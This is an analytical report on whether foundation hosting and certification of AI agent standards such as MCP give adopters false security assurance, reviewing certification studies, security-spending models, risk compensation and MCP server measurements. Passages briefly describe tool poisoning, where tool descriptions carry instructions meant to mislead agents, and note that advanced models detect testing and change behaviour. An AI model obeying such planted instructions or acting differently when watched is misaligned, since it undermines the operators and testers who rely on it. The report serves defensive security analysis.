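Earlier work mostly agrees. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) covers 211 certified manufacturers on US stock markets and reports that safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability all improved after certification. The gains were larger in firms with more complex operations and in firms where a problem in one part spreads quickly to others. These firms had also chosen to be certified, so the same doubt applies. A much smaller comparison of six companies in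 Iran found that injury rates were no lower in certified years, and only one of the three certified companies improved.

For computer security, the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is a closer comparison because it requires specific protections such as firewalls, access controls and prompt security updates. The British government has cited a figure of 92 percent fewer insurance claims from organisations with the scheme's controls. The protections plausibly prevent many common attacks, but careful organisations are also more likely to adopt them, and the figure doesn't separate these two effects. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, is closer in design to OHSAS 18001 because it certifies a management system. The workplace safety results show that such a certificate can be informative, but establishing whether ISO/IEC 27001 certification is would take a similar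 comparison of security breaches at certified and uncertified companies.

### What separates the better schemes

The table compares the schemes for which the evidence says most about who joined or what happened afterwards.

| Scheme | Who checks | What they check | Who joins | What changes after joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | TRUSTe, for a fee from the site | Mostly the site's own account of its practices | Sites more likely than average to be untrustworthy | Not measured |
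| BBBOnLine privacy seal | BBBOnLine, for a fee from the site | Privacy rules, local membership and complaint record | Sites about as trustworthy as average, or slightly more so | Not measured |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The company itself | Management practices | Companies that pollute more than expected | Pollution no better and perhaps worse, but fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors | Management practices | Members of the trade association | No detectable effect from adding the auditors |
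| OHSAS 18001 | Outside certification bodies, for a fee from the workplace | Management practices | Workplaces with fewer injuries than similar ones | About 20 percent fewer injuries and illnesses |

Whether a scheme measured results does not fully explain whether it worked. OHSAS 18001 auditors checked procedures, much as Responsible Care's did after 2005, yet the OHSAS certificate was still informative. Who paid for the assessment doesn't explain the differences either, since TRUSTe and the OHSAS certifiers both charged the organisations they assessed.

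The schemes differ more clearly in who chose to join. A chemical company had to accept Responsible Care to stay in its trade association, and before 2005 it could assess its own compliance. For a company with a bad record, that was an easy way to look respectable. A factory that applies for a safety certificate pays outsiders to inspect it, which is less attractive if its machines are unsafe. That makes the certificate a signal in the economist's sense. But the schemes also differ in industry, period and measure of success, so a comparison of five rows can only suggest this explanation.

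How auditors are paid matters, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. Industrial plants there had to choose and pay their own auditors, who reported the plants' pollution to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year trial with the regulator at 473 plants. For about half, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other teams repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

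Under the usual system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, although true emissions were often higher. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Because the researchers chose these plants at random, the improvement can be attributed to the change of system. None of the other studies of certificates here can establish causation.

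The trial changed several things together, so its results don't separate the effect of who paid the auditors from the effect of the repeat measurements. The auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish a plant. A similar reform at a private certifier might achieve less, because a plant that disliked an honest report could leave. Still, the Gujarat results suggest why the OHSAS results might have been even better under different rules, and why a certificate deserves somewhat less trust when the client chose the auditor.

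Inspections by a public body, which companies neither choose nor pay for, can also improve safety. California's workplace-safety regulator inspects some workplaces at random, and those inspections reduced injuries and their costs. Researchers detected no harm to the companies.

The threat of losing a label is harder to assess because the weak schemes rarely used it. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US nuclear industry set up to police its own safety. The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the government regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But the industry had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so the sanctions may not be the only reason for the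 institute's success.

### How much of this applies to a foundation label

The favourable results on certification apply only weakly to AAIF labels. An OHSAS 18001 certificate covers the procedures that a factory's own workers use, so it describes the place where the harm would happen. An AAIF label describes a shared project, while the harm would happen in an adopter's own deployment. Even if hosted projects turned out to be unusually secure, that would be weaker evidence about a deployment than a safety certificate is about a factory.

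The worst of the unfavourable results, adverse selection among sites with TRUSTe's seal, probably doesn't carry over either. The seal attracted sites with something to hide, and they could keep hiding it. A vendor that gives a project to a foundation hands over the trademark and works in public with other companies' engineers, who can read the code. A vendor trying to conceal bad security would be unlikely to choose that. There is no sign of adverse selection at the AAIF, but nobody seems to have checked by comparing hosted projects with similar ones elsewhere.

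ISO 9001 may be the best guide to how much an AAIF stage indicates about security. Customers could learn something from ISO 9001 certification about whether a company would last, but much less about injuries. If an AAIF stage is similar, an adopter who relies on it for security would do slightly better than chance and would be mistaken to expect much more.

Foundation hosting also lacks the central conflict of interest in certification, because the AAIF doesn't sell its stages to projects. There is a milder conflict, since some companies represented on the technical committee have contributed projects. This matters little while the committee is judging adoption and community, which outsiders can check, but it would matter more if the committee began to judge security.

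The AAIF could guard against that case fairly cheaply by adapting the approach used in Gujarat. It could pay reviewers from its members' dues, assign them to projects itself, and have a second team repeat a few of the reviews. The CNCF already does part of this through its centrally run audit programme. The reviewers would also need to check something more demanding than whether a project has a security policy, or the AAIF would risk repeating what Responsible Care did in 2005.

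### Certificates for AI systems and agents

An adopter who wants more than a foundation label can now look for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 management-system standard for AI, similar to ISO 9001. It covers how an organisation assigns responsibility for AI, assesses the risks and reviews its systems. The certificate belongs to the organisation, which may run dozens of agents of very different quality.

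In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) rated ISO/IEC 42001 and nine other instruments for governing AI. They gave the standard their top rating for independent assurance and for covering a system's whole life, but their lowest for evidence of the system's impact. None of the ten instruments requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves. The paper is mainly concerned with benefits, but a certificate for sound management can also leave harm unmeasured. A company could hold regular risk reviews, document them well and still run an agent that leaks customer records.

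They argue that AI companies currently get too little reward for being careful. Buyers can't tell a safe system from an unsafe one with the same marketing, so they discount everyone's claims, and a company that pays for a safety team can't charge more for its product. Publishing test results doesn't solve this, because an honest company gives critics a list of its weaknesses, while a competitor that publishes nothing doesn't. In a 2026 survey they cite, 73 percent of 56 venture-capital practitioners agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

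Papakonstantinou and colleagues therefore propose independent certification of deployed systems, with several tiers that each require stronger evidence than the last. The assessor should have no conflict of interest with the AI industry, and the scheme should publish its methods and regularly check whether different certifiers reach the same verdict. The Gujarat and TRUSTe cases both support the call for independence. Checking certifiers against each other resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, although two certifiers that make the same mistake would still agree.

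Their choice of models is less convincing. One is SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect customer data, which became nearly compulsory because large buyers began to demand it from suppliers. This shows that buyers can make a certificate spread without a law, but not that certified suppliers have fewer breaches. TRUSTe's seal also spread, to Microsoft and eBay among others. Another model is LEED, which rates green buildings and lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. That may be fine for energy and water, but good documentation shouldn't make up for giving an agent unlimited power to issue refunds.

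Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Factory managers can also tidy up before an inspection, but their machines usually change little from month to month. An adopter can replace an agent's model in an afternoon, so a yearly certificate could describe a system that no longer exists.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company developed AIUC-1, a standard specifically for AI agents, to address some of these problems. The company combines certification with technical testing and insurance. Insurance could improve the incentives, because whoever pays for an agent's failures loses money when a certificate is too generous. TRUSTe, by contrast, collected fees but bore almost none of the cost of its mistakes. The benefit depends on how much of the loss the certifier or its partners bear, since a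 certifier that earns fees while a separate insurer pays the claims has much the same incentives as TRUSTe did.

None of this is yet evidence that certified agents are safer. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue from other industries and do not compare incidents at certified and uncertified AI systems. Insurers could make that comparison fairly easily, because they know which customers hold a certificate and which have made a claim. They would need to compare customers with similar agents and permissions, or they would repeat the weakness in the Cyber Essentials figure. Claims would also miss any harm to outsiders who never find out about it, such as people whose data an agent has sent to the wrong company.

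## Whether reassurance reduces adopters' own controls

The third premise is that false assurance leads adopters to cut back their own controls or never build them. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from an economic model of security spending and from studies of how people behave when they feel protected from car crashes, computer attacks and software flaws.

### Four reasons to spend less

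The company whose agent pays refunds might have good reason to stop having an engineer review every new tool server. If outside auditors have already examined the same code and the maintainers have fixed the problems found, a second review may not be worth a week of an engineer's time.

It may also be an example of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because one feels better protected. The protection can be real, as it is for someone who drives faster in a car with good brakes. Risk compensation involves false assurance only when the protection is imaginary, as it would be if the company wrongly believed that a foundation had checked the server.

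*Cyber Insurance for Cyber Resilience* (2023) defines moral hazard as the tendency to behave more recklessly when one doesn't fully bear the risk. It can arise even when the company knows exactly how dangerous the server is. The company might skip the review because its customers would suffer most of the harm. A foundation label doesn't create moral hazard in the usual way, since foundations don't compensate adopters for breaches. But it might protect an individual engineer, who could find a bad choice easier to defend if the Linux Foundation hosted the project, though this is a guess.

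Free riding means leaving others to do a job that benefits everyone. If a review of a popular server costs $20,000 and would save each of fifty companies $5,000, the companies would save $250,000 together, but none would pay for it alone. They may all know that nobody has done the review. A foundation could solve this by charging each company $400 to fund the review. Hosting would then make adopters safer while they spent less on their own reviews.

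Learning that nobody had checked the server would probably lead the company to resume its reviews only if it had stopped them because it believed someone had. The news would have little effect on a company that expects its customers to bear the loss or is waiting for someone else to pay for a check.

### What a false belief costs

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, developed a model of how much a company should spend on protecting information. The company starts with a vulnerability *v*, the probability that an attack succeeds if it spends nothing extra. It then spends *z* dollars on security. In one version of the model, the probability of a breach falls to *v*/(*az* + 1), where *a* measures how much protection each dollar buys. If a breach would cost *L* dollars, the company wants to minimise its spending plus its expected loss:

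*z* + *vL*/(*az* + 1)

It should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. That gives the best level of spending:

*z* = (√(*vaL*) − 1)/*a*

In an invented example, the refund company is certain to be attacked this year, and a breach would cost it $1 million. The value of *a* is 0.00001 per dollar, so spending $100,000 halves the probability of a breach. The true vulnerability is 0.6, but the company believes it is 0.3 because of a foundation's logo.

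| | Company knows *v* is 0.6 | Company believes *v* is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on controls | $145,000 | $73,000 |
| Actual chance of a breach | 24% | 35% |
| Expected loss from a breach | $245,000 | $346,000 |
| Total expected cost | $390,000 | $420,000 |

The false belief raises the expected loss by about $101,000, but the company saves about $72,000 on controls, so it ends up only about $30,000 worse off.

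Small mistakes cost the company little. If it believed its vulnerability was 0.55 instead of 0.6, it would spend about $10,400 less and its expected loss would rise by about $10,900, so the mistake would cost it less than $500. This is because, near the best level of spending, cutting a dollar adds only slightly more than a dollar to expected losses. A company therefore has little reason to pay for better information if the label effect is small. Large mistakes can cost much more. If the company thought its vulnerability was 0.1 or less, it would spend nothing and face an expected loss of $600,000.

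Experience might not correct the mistake quickly either. The company that believes *v* is 0.3 expects a 17 percent chance of a breach after its spending, but the true chance is 35 percent. It would still avoid a breach in about two years out of three, and each of those years would seem to confirm its belief.

The model also shows that low spending does not prove a company has made a mistake. Gordon and Loeb show that the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss in either of the two versions they analyse, and the limit is 25 percent in the version used here. The well-informed company spends 24 percent of its expected loss. An outsider who saw it accept a one-in-four chance of losing $1 million might think it careless, although it has made the best available choice.

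The simplified model assumes that the company considers only average costs, faces one kind of attack and can buy protection in any amount. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple way to find the probabilities. The model is useful for working out whether a false belief raises or lowers spending and who pays as a result, but not for setting a budget.

### When customers bear part of the loss

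Now suppose a breach would also cost the company's customers $1 million, which the company never has to repay. Its spending doesn't change, because it considers only its own loss. But the false belief now also raises the customers' expected loss by $101,000. The mistake costs the company and its customers about $131,000 in total, and the company pays less than a quarter of that.

The imbalance is even greater for small mistakes. When the company believes the figure is 0.55 instead of 0.6, it loses less than $500 while its customers lose about $10,900. So the best reason to worry about a modest label effect is the harm to people outside the company, such as customers whose records an agent leaks.

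Correcting the belief would solve only part of the problem. It would raise the misled company's spending from $73,000 to $145,000, but if the company also had to pay for both losses, it would spend about $246,000. False assurance therefore accounts for only about 41 percent of the $173,000 gap. The rest is moral hazard, which would remain even without the logos. It isn't underinvestment in the sense used here, because the company would still choose to spend $145,000 if it knew the true risk.

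Liability could therefore help even if nobody's beliefs changed. A company that wrongly believed its vulnerability was 0.3, but had to repay its customers in full, would spend $145,000, the same as a well-informed company that didn't have to repay them.

### When false assurance increases spending

So far, a company that feels safer spends less. This need not happen. In the second version of Gordon and Loeb's model, the probability of a breach is *v* raised to the power (*az* + 1), which makes very vulnerable information extremely expensive to protect. With the same values for *a* and the loss, the best spending rises with vulnerability and then collapses:

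| Vulnerability the company believes in | Best spending, first version | Best spending, second version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | $73,000 | $107,000 |
| 0.60 | $145,000 | $219,000 |
| 0.75 | $174,000 | $267,000 |
| 0.90 | $200,000 | $0 |

At a vulnerability of 0.9, the first dollar of spending in the second version reduces the expected loss by only 95 cents, so a well-informed company spends nothing. If a label leads the company to believe that its vulnerability is 0.6, it spends $219,000. That leaves it about $34,000 worse off than if it had spent nothing, but its customers benefit because the chance of a breach falls from 90 to 71 percent.

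In Gordon and Loeb's example, so many people may know about a company's plan to sell one of its units that monitoring them all would cost more than it was worth. An agent that reads email from strangers and has access to many systems might be similar, if each additional filter stops only a few of the hidden instructions the agent receives. A security team that thinks the problem is hopeless might do nothing, whereas a team with too much confidence in the standard might at least try to protect the agent.

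In the model, however, the company cannot choose to forgo the agent. Suppose the agent is worth $700,000 a year. A company that knows its vulnerability is 0.9 expects to lose $900,000 and would keep the agent switched off. The misled company expects to pay only $415,000 for controls and breaches combined, so it uses the agent, and its true expected cost is about $934,000. False assurance could thus do harm by encouraging risky deployments, even at companies where it also increases spending on controls.

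Nobody knows which version describes agent controls better, or whether either does. At moderate levels of vulnerability, both support the third premise. The prediction reverses only if adopters first believe their agents are nearly impossible to protect and then become more hopeful.

### Seat belts and careless driving

Economists have argued about risk compensation in cars for half a century. In a 1975 paper, Sam Peltzman studied the first US car safety regulations, which came into force in the 1960s and required seat belts and other devices. He concluded that drivers who felt safer drove less carefully, so accidents became more frequent but less harmful, and the number of driver deaths didn't change. In a later interview with Chris Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it today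 to redo it. He still defends the basic idea and says the debate is about how large the response is in particular cases.

Most later tests found some offsetting response, according to *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, but they relied on aggregate data. In a moderate example, *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found that drivers became somewhat less careful but that the safety devices' direct benefits were much larger.

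A better test is whether seat belt use leads to more deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A driver's belt can't protect them, so more of them should die if belts make drivers careless. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on belt use and deaths from every US state and the District of Columbia between 1983 and 1997. They studied changes in belt use that followed new laws, because people are more likely to buckle up when they expect danger, which makes belts look harmful in a simple comparison of belt use and deaths. A law raised belt use by about 22 percentage points if police could stop drivers for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 points if police could fine only drivers they had stopped for something else.

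Greater belt use reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019 and found mostly the same results. In a few versions of the analysis, they found more deaths outside cars, notably after states moved to stricter enforcement and when larger states were given more weight. Some risk compensation is therefore possible, but it seems small.

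These results count against assuming that people who feel safer must become careless, but they are less reassuring about labels than they seem. If drivers lose a tenth of a seat belt's benefit by driving faster, they still keep the other nine tenths. A label with no security check behind it provides no protection, so any carelessness it causes is a net harm. Seat belt laws also forced belts on people who might not have felt much safer with them, whereas adopters who rely on a label do so because it reassures them.

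### Cyber insurance and security spending

Cyber insurance is closer to the subject, because companies get some protection from outside and then decide how much to spend on their own defences. Oyima-Antseleve (2023), in *Ahead of the Breach*, studied large listed US companies, using records of past breaches and outside ratings of their security. Among companies that faced greater cyber risk, the insured ones didn't significantly increase their IT spending, but uninsured ones toward the lower end of the spending range did. Insured companies also tended to have worse risk profiles and more attacks. Oyima-Antseleve concludes that insurance replaces investment in defence.

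The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. Companies rarely publish their IT spending, so the study uses research costs and general overheads instead, which include a lot of spending unrelated to security. Adverse selection could also explain the pattern, if companies that already expect trouble are more likely to buy insurance.

The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry body, has gathered surveys that suggest applying for insurance leads companies to strengthen their own controls instead. In one by Sophos, 76 percent of companies said they had invested more in security to apply for insurance. In another, by Delinea, about 96 percent had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Sophos and Delinea both sell security products, and respondents may exaggerate their diligence. But insurers do sometimes refuse customers with weak security. Allianz turned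 down an airport that, among other failings, didn't require a second proof of identity for remote access.

The insurance broker Marsh ran a different test with the University of St. Gallen. Marsh's *MythBusters* uses more than a decade of data on clients with under $1 billion in revenue to compare companies that bought cyber insurance with companies that didn't but had previously had similar rates of ransomware attacks. It found no evidence that attacks increased after a purchase. That isn't enough to support its headline claim that buying insurance doesn't change the risk, and Marsh earns money from selling insurance. Still, if insured companies had badly neglected their defences, some sign of it should probably have appeared.

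Insurers have ways to prevent carelessness that foundations lack. *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, by Adriko and Nurse, examines the application forms on which insurers ask about security controls, and notes that insurers often require certain controls before providing cover. According to *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, insurers can also tie the premium to the care a customer takes, though they have to keep checking that care. Even these incentives can be weak. The Geneva Association points out that saving $10,000 on a policy that pays at most $100,000 is unlikely to persuade a company to spend $100,000 on security.

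The AAIF sets no comparable requirements for adopters. A company can download MCP without telling anyone whether it keeps logs, and the foundation can't charge it more for having none. If insurance increases security spending because insurers demand it, there is no reason to expect a foundation's logo to have the same effect. The evidence that insurance replaces defences is also hard to apply to a foundation, because an insurer pays after a breach and a foundation doesn't.

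Studies of insurance suggest that researchers should measure more than prevention. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* presents a model in which insurance usually leads a company to do less to prevent breaches but more to limit the damage afterwards. A reassured adopter might similarly stop reviewing tool servers but keep good logs and backups, and a study that counted only reviews would then overstate the harm.

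### Log4j

The Apache Software Foundation, one of the best-known open-source foundations, hosts Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep logs. A flaw disclosed in December 2021 let attackers take over many systems by getting Log4j to record a particular line of text, for example by typing it into a chat box. Apache released a fix within days, and then several more because the first was incomplete.

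Many users were slow to respond. In late 2023 the security company Veracode examined about 38,000 applications that used Log4j and reported that 38 percent had a vulnerable version. Only 2.8 percent of the applications still had the famous flaw, and another 3.8 percent had a later version with a different one. Another 32 percent used an old version that Apache stopped supporting in 2015, which doesn't have the famous flaw but has others that Apache will never fix.

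Most of the applications Veracode examined were free of the flaw that made headlines, but about a third ran software that its maintainers had abandoned eight years earlier. Apache's name evidently didn't ensure that users looked after their own systems, though this doesn't show that the name made them careless.

Many companies didn't know they had Log4j, so Apache's reputation can't have reassured them about it. Google's engineers found soon after the disclosure that most of the affected Java packages used it only indirectly, through another component. Updating can also be slow and expensive, especially if a supplier controls the product that contains the flaw. And companies neglect components from all sorts of sources. Veracode has found that developers never update most of the outside components they include in their programs.

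The timing also makes reassurance a weak explanation for the delay. By mid-December 2021, governments and newspapers were warning that Log4j was dangerous, so any comfort the Apache name had offered before then is unlikely to explain much of the delay that remained two years later. To detect an effect of the name, researchers would need to compare how quickly the same companies fixed Log4j and equally serious flaws in similar components that had no foundation behind them.

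Log4j may be better evidence of free riding. The dangerous feature had been in the software since 2013, but the flaw was reported only in November 2021, by an engineer at Alibaba. During that time, thousands of companies depended on Log4j, including some with excellent security teams. The volunteers who maintained it had few resources for a review, but any of these companies could have paid for one. Perhaps each expected another to do it, though the flaw may also have been hard to spot.

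### When a shared standard makes controls cheaper

Hosting could also plausibly increase adopters' controls. A company with fifty separate integrations has to set up permissions and logging fifty times. If all its agents use one protocol, it can apply many of those rules at a single gateway, which is why one of MCP's maintainers described the protocol as a useful control point. Security companies can also sell one product to thousands of adopters instead of building a new one for each, and they have more reason to do so if a foundation makes the standard likely to last.

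Cheaper controls correspond to a higher value of *a* in Gordon and Loeb's model. Suppose it doubles, so that $50,000 now halves the probability of a breach. In the first version of the model, with a true vulnerability of 0.6 and a loss of $1 million as before, the results are:

| What the company believes | Controls | Spending | Actual chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* is 0.6, which is correct | Original cost | $145,000 | 24% |
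| *v* is 0.3 | Original cost | $73,000 | 35% |
| *v* is 0.6, which is correct | Half the cost | $123,000 | 17% |
| *v* is 0.3 | Half the cost | $72,000 | 24% |

If hosting halved a company's perceived vulnerability and also doubled what each dollar spent on controls could buy, the misled company would spend half as much as a well-informed company paying the original prices, and be exactly as safe. The third premise would be true, since the company would spend less because of a false belief, but there would be no more breaches than before, so the fourth premise, that more harm results, would be false. The company would still be less safe than if it had the cheaper controls and knew how vulnerable it was.

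Cheaper controls could also persuade companies that currently have no controls to adopt some. In the original example, the right controls reduce the well-informed company's total expected cost by about $210,000, from $600,000 to $390,000. If the company first had to spend $250,000 building a gateway, it would be better off with no controls. If a shared standard let it install a ready-made gateway for $50,000, it would do so and spend another $145,000 running it well.

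Foundation hosting accounts for only part of any such savings. MCP was already a shared protocol when Anthropic ran it alone, so the savings from sharing a protocol began before the transfer. Hosting adds whatever savings come from the promise of stability, and from tools such as agentgateway and OpenSandbox if the foundation helps them improve or spread. Nobody has measured the size of that contribution.

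Spending alone can't show which effect is stronger. In the table, a well-informed company's spending falls from $145,000 to $123,000 when controls get cheaper, even though the company becomes safer. A more useful measure is how widely a company uses controls, such as the share of its agents that have narrow permissions or need human approval for costly actions. If hosting mainly makes controls cheaper, that share should rise after a standard moves to a foundation, even at companies whose security budgets shrink.

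## What measurements of agent deployments show

Outsiders can observe some controls without a company's help. They can check whether an MCP server on the public internet requires a login, whether its published code contains known types of flaws, and whether an open-source application requires a person's approval before its agent uses a tool. Researchers have made all three checks since 2025 and found many weak controls, but the most alarming percentages depend heavily on which servers they counted.

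### Logins on public servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count of logins. The researchers used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet services, to collect 28,715 candidate addresses. They then sent each address the opening message of an MCP connection, and 7,973 replied as a live server would.

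| How the server checks who is connecting | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3,233 | 41% |
| A fixed key or token, which works much like a shared password | 2,312 | 29% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30% |

A server that offers public weather data has little to protect, so leaving out a login isn't always careless. When Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, however, was a company's customer database intended for internal use. Anyone who connected could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or office addresses. The share of servers that put people at risk is therefore probably well below 41 percent, though a spot check can't establish how far below.

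*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8 percent of tested servers lacked OAuth. Padilla found 640 live servers over four rounds of scanning in July 2026 and ran automated security tests on 414 of them. But a server without OAuth may still require a key. Zhou and colleagues found that about 70 percent of servers lack OAuth, while only 41 percent require no login at all. Padilla also excluded servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error, which removed many of the better-protected servers from the sample.

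A more useful figure from the same paper is that 106 of 464 servers (23 percent) in the third round let anyone use their tools without a credential. Even this figure excludes servers that refused the opening message, so the share among all the live servers Padilla found was probably lower.

The tests did find serious problems. Padilla verified 68 vulnerabilities by hand and reported them to the maintainers. The 640 servers also offered 687 tools that, judging by their names and descriptions, could run commands on the server's computer with no access control, though one server can offer dozens of tools. Three days after the third round, 193 of the 464 servers had disappeared, so many were probably experiments that no company depended on. Of the 41 servers Padilla rated most dangerous, only 9 had disappeared.

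### Flaws in the code

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, collected 1,899 server projects in March 2025, a number other researchers often repeat. The study's security results cover only the 583 projects with at least ten GitHub stars. A general-purpose code scanner found vulnerabilities in 42 of those, or 7.2 percent. The most common problem was a password or key left in the code.

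They also looked for tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains instructions meant to mislead the agent. This took much more work per server, so they drew 83 projects at random and managed to scan 73. They report possible tool poisoning in four of the 73, or 5.5 percent. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 13 percent. Zhou and colleagues cite the result as 5.5 percent of 1,899 servers.

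For *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Li and Gao (2025) gathered 67,057 entries from six public registries, none of them the MCP project's own. They could analyse the code of only about 31,000, of which 833, a little under 3 percent, had exploitable flaws. They were at least as worried about the registries, which list servers with little vetting and don't keep checking that a link still leads to its original owner. A developer could install a server that had changed owners since it was listed.

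Other researchers have reported far higher rates. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) reports at least one weakness in 86 percent of 222 Python servers. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 servers and found that existing scanners flagged 96.89 percent of them as risky. But when they checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were real. Different scanners also often gave different results for the same server.

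| Study | Servers | What counts as a problem | Share of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | About 31,000 | An exploitable flaw, according to the researchers' own tool | 3% |
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 | A vulnerability, according to a general code scanner | 7% |
| *MCP-in-SoS* | 222 | Any listed weakness, according to at least one of three analysers | 86% |
| Chen and colleagues | 64,611 | Any alert from existing scanners | 97% |

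Most of the spread from 3 to 97 percent must come from the methods, because the servers can't differ that much. Only the method is certain to have changed between Hasan and colleagues' 7 percent from 2025 and the 86 percent from 2026, so the apparent collapse in security after MCP moved to the foundation may not be real.

Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, did more to check their alerts. Their software produced 27,123 alerts on 10,121 servers. They tested 150 alerts from a varied subset of 100 servers in an isolated environment and confirmed 124. This shows that most of the alerts are real, but not what share of servers has a problem. Nearly a third of all the alerts involved two or more tools on one server that looked harmless separately but were dangerous together. An adopter who carefully reviews third-party tools one at a time could still miss these.

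### Asking a person first

Besides servers, a deployment includes the applications that run the agent and decide which tool calls go ahead. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) studied these in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*. They collected 1,723 open-source applications from GitHub, again leaving out projects with fewer than ten stars, and had a language model read the most relevant files in each. The model's answers matched their own labels about 98 percent of the time on 50 applications they had labelled themselves.

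| Control in the application's code | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Keeps a log of at least some tool activity | 90.8% |
| Lets the user enable or disable particular servers or tools | 77.2% |
| Makes a person approve a call before the tool runs | 37.2% |
| Has neither an approval step nor a way to disable tools | 20.0% |

In most of these applications, then, the model's request is enough to send the money once someone has enabled a payment tool. Logging would help the company find a bad refund afterwards.

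The 37 percent figure describes the applications' code, and practice could be better or worse. Users can switch off an approval step, and a company can put a gateway such as agentgateway in front of an application that lacks one. About three in ten of the applications are developer tools or infrastructure, where stopping to ask a person may make little sense. Li and Gao tested four widely used products, Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline, and report that they ask users to confirm each tool call by default, though users can let tools run automatically.

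The order of the controls in the table suggests that developers add them roughly in order of how little they annoy users, an explanation that doesn't involve foundations. Logs never interrupt anyone, a list of permitted tools takes a few minutes to set up, and approval steps interrupt people all day.

### Whether servers followed the login rules

MCP's login rules changed quickly, as Zhou and colleagues recount. The first version, from November 2024, didn't require logins for remote servers, because MCP began as a way to connect programs on one computer. The March 2025 version required OAuth 2.1 for logins over the web and made client programs use PKCE, a one-time check that makes an intercepted login code useless to a thief. The June 2025 version required a server to check that each access token was meant for it, and the November 2025 version introduced a safer way for unfamiliar clients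 to identify themselves. The July 2026 version removed the opening handshake from connections and had each request carry its own version information.

Researchers disagree about whether the specification requires logins. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, describes OAuth as mandatory for hosted servers with many customers. Padilla calls it optional, as do Zha and colleagues. If it is optional, operators decide whether to require logins and the specification governs only how those logins work, so a server open to everyone can comply. The 41 percent of servers with no login would then not be evidence that operators ignore the specification.

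The evidence of neglect is better for servers that do use OAuth. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them in detail and found 325 flaws, at least one on each server. On 81 servers, the login service accepted requests without PKCE or with a weakened form of it, so a client program that didn't use PKCE properly would have had no protection. These 119 servers aren't typical, however. The researchers started with 2,428 servers that used OAuth, kept the 1,118 that let new clients register automatically, and then removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test, including 316 that were behind strict corporate access controls and may well have been the most secure.

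In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how many servers had adopted the July 2026 revision. They drew 1,000 entries at random from the MCP Registry and contacted the same addresses in October and November. In November they could determine the supported versions for 549 servers, and 400 of these (73 percent) offered only the older kind of connection.

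That was an improvement on 80 percent in October, but part of it came from an outage at a single host, which removed 46 older servers from the count. Among the 422 older servers that Wang and colleagues could observe both times, 27 had added the new version, and 16 of those were under one domain, so a single operator may well have made more than half of the month's updates.

Wang and colleagues' data also give a rough idea of which login rules a server's software was written for. In November, 523 servers accepted the old handshake. Of these, 185 (35 percent) replied with a version from before November 2025, including 17 with the original version, which had no login requirement. A version number doesn't establish how carefully a server checks logins, and a server on an old version may check them well. The researchers also couldn't see the version of most servers that demanded a login first,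 and those servers may have more careful operators.

Slow upgrading doesn't necessarily indicate complacency, because old versions of MCP still work and the specification sets no date for retiring them. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 51 Python applications in which 49 still worked with Python 2 about eight years after the release of Python 3.

### The OX Security dispute

In April 2026 the security firm OX Security reported unsafe behaviour that it blamed on MCP itself, whereas most earlier reports had blamed particular servers. According to mcp.directory's *MCP Security 2026*, the firm put the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 exposed servers and over 200 open-source projects, with up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total. MCP's side replied that the behaviour was "expected". The two sides mostly disagreed about whether the protocol's owners or the developers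 who build on it should supply the safeguard.

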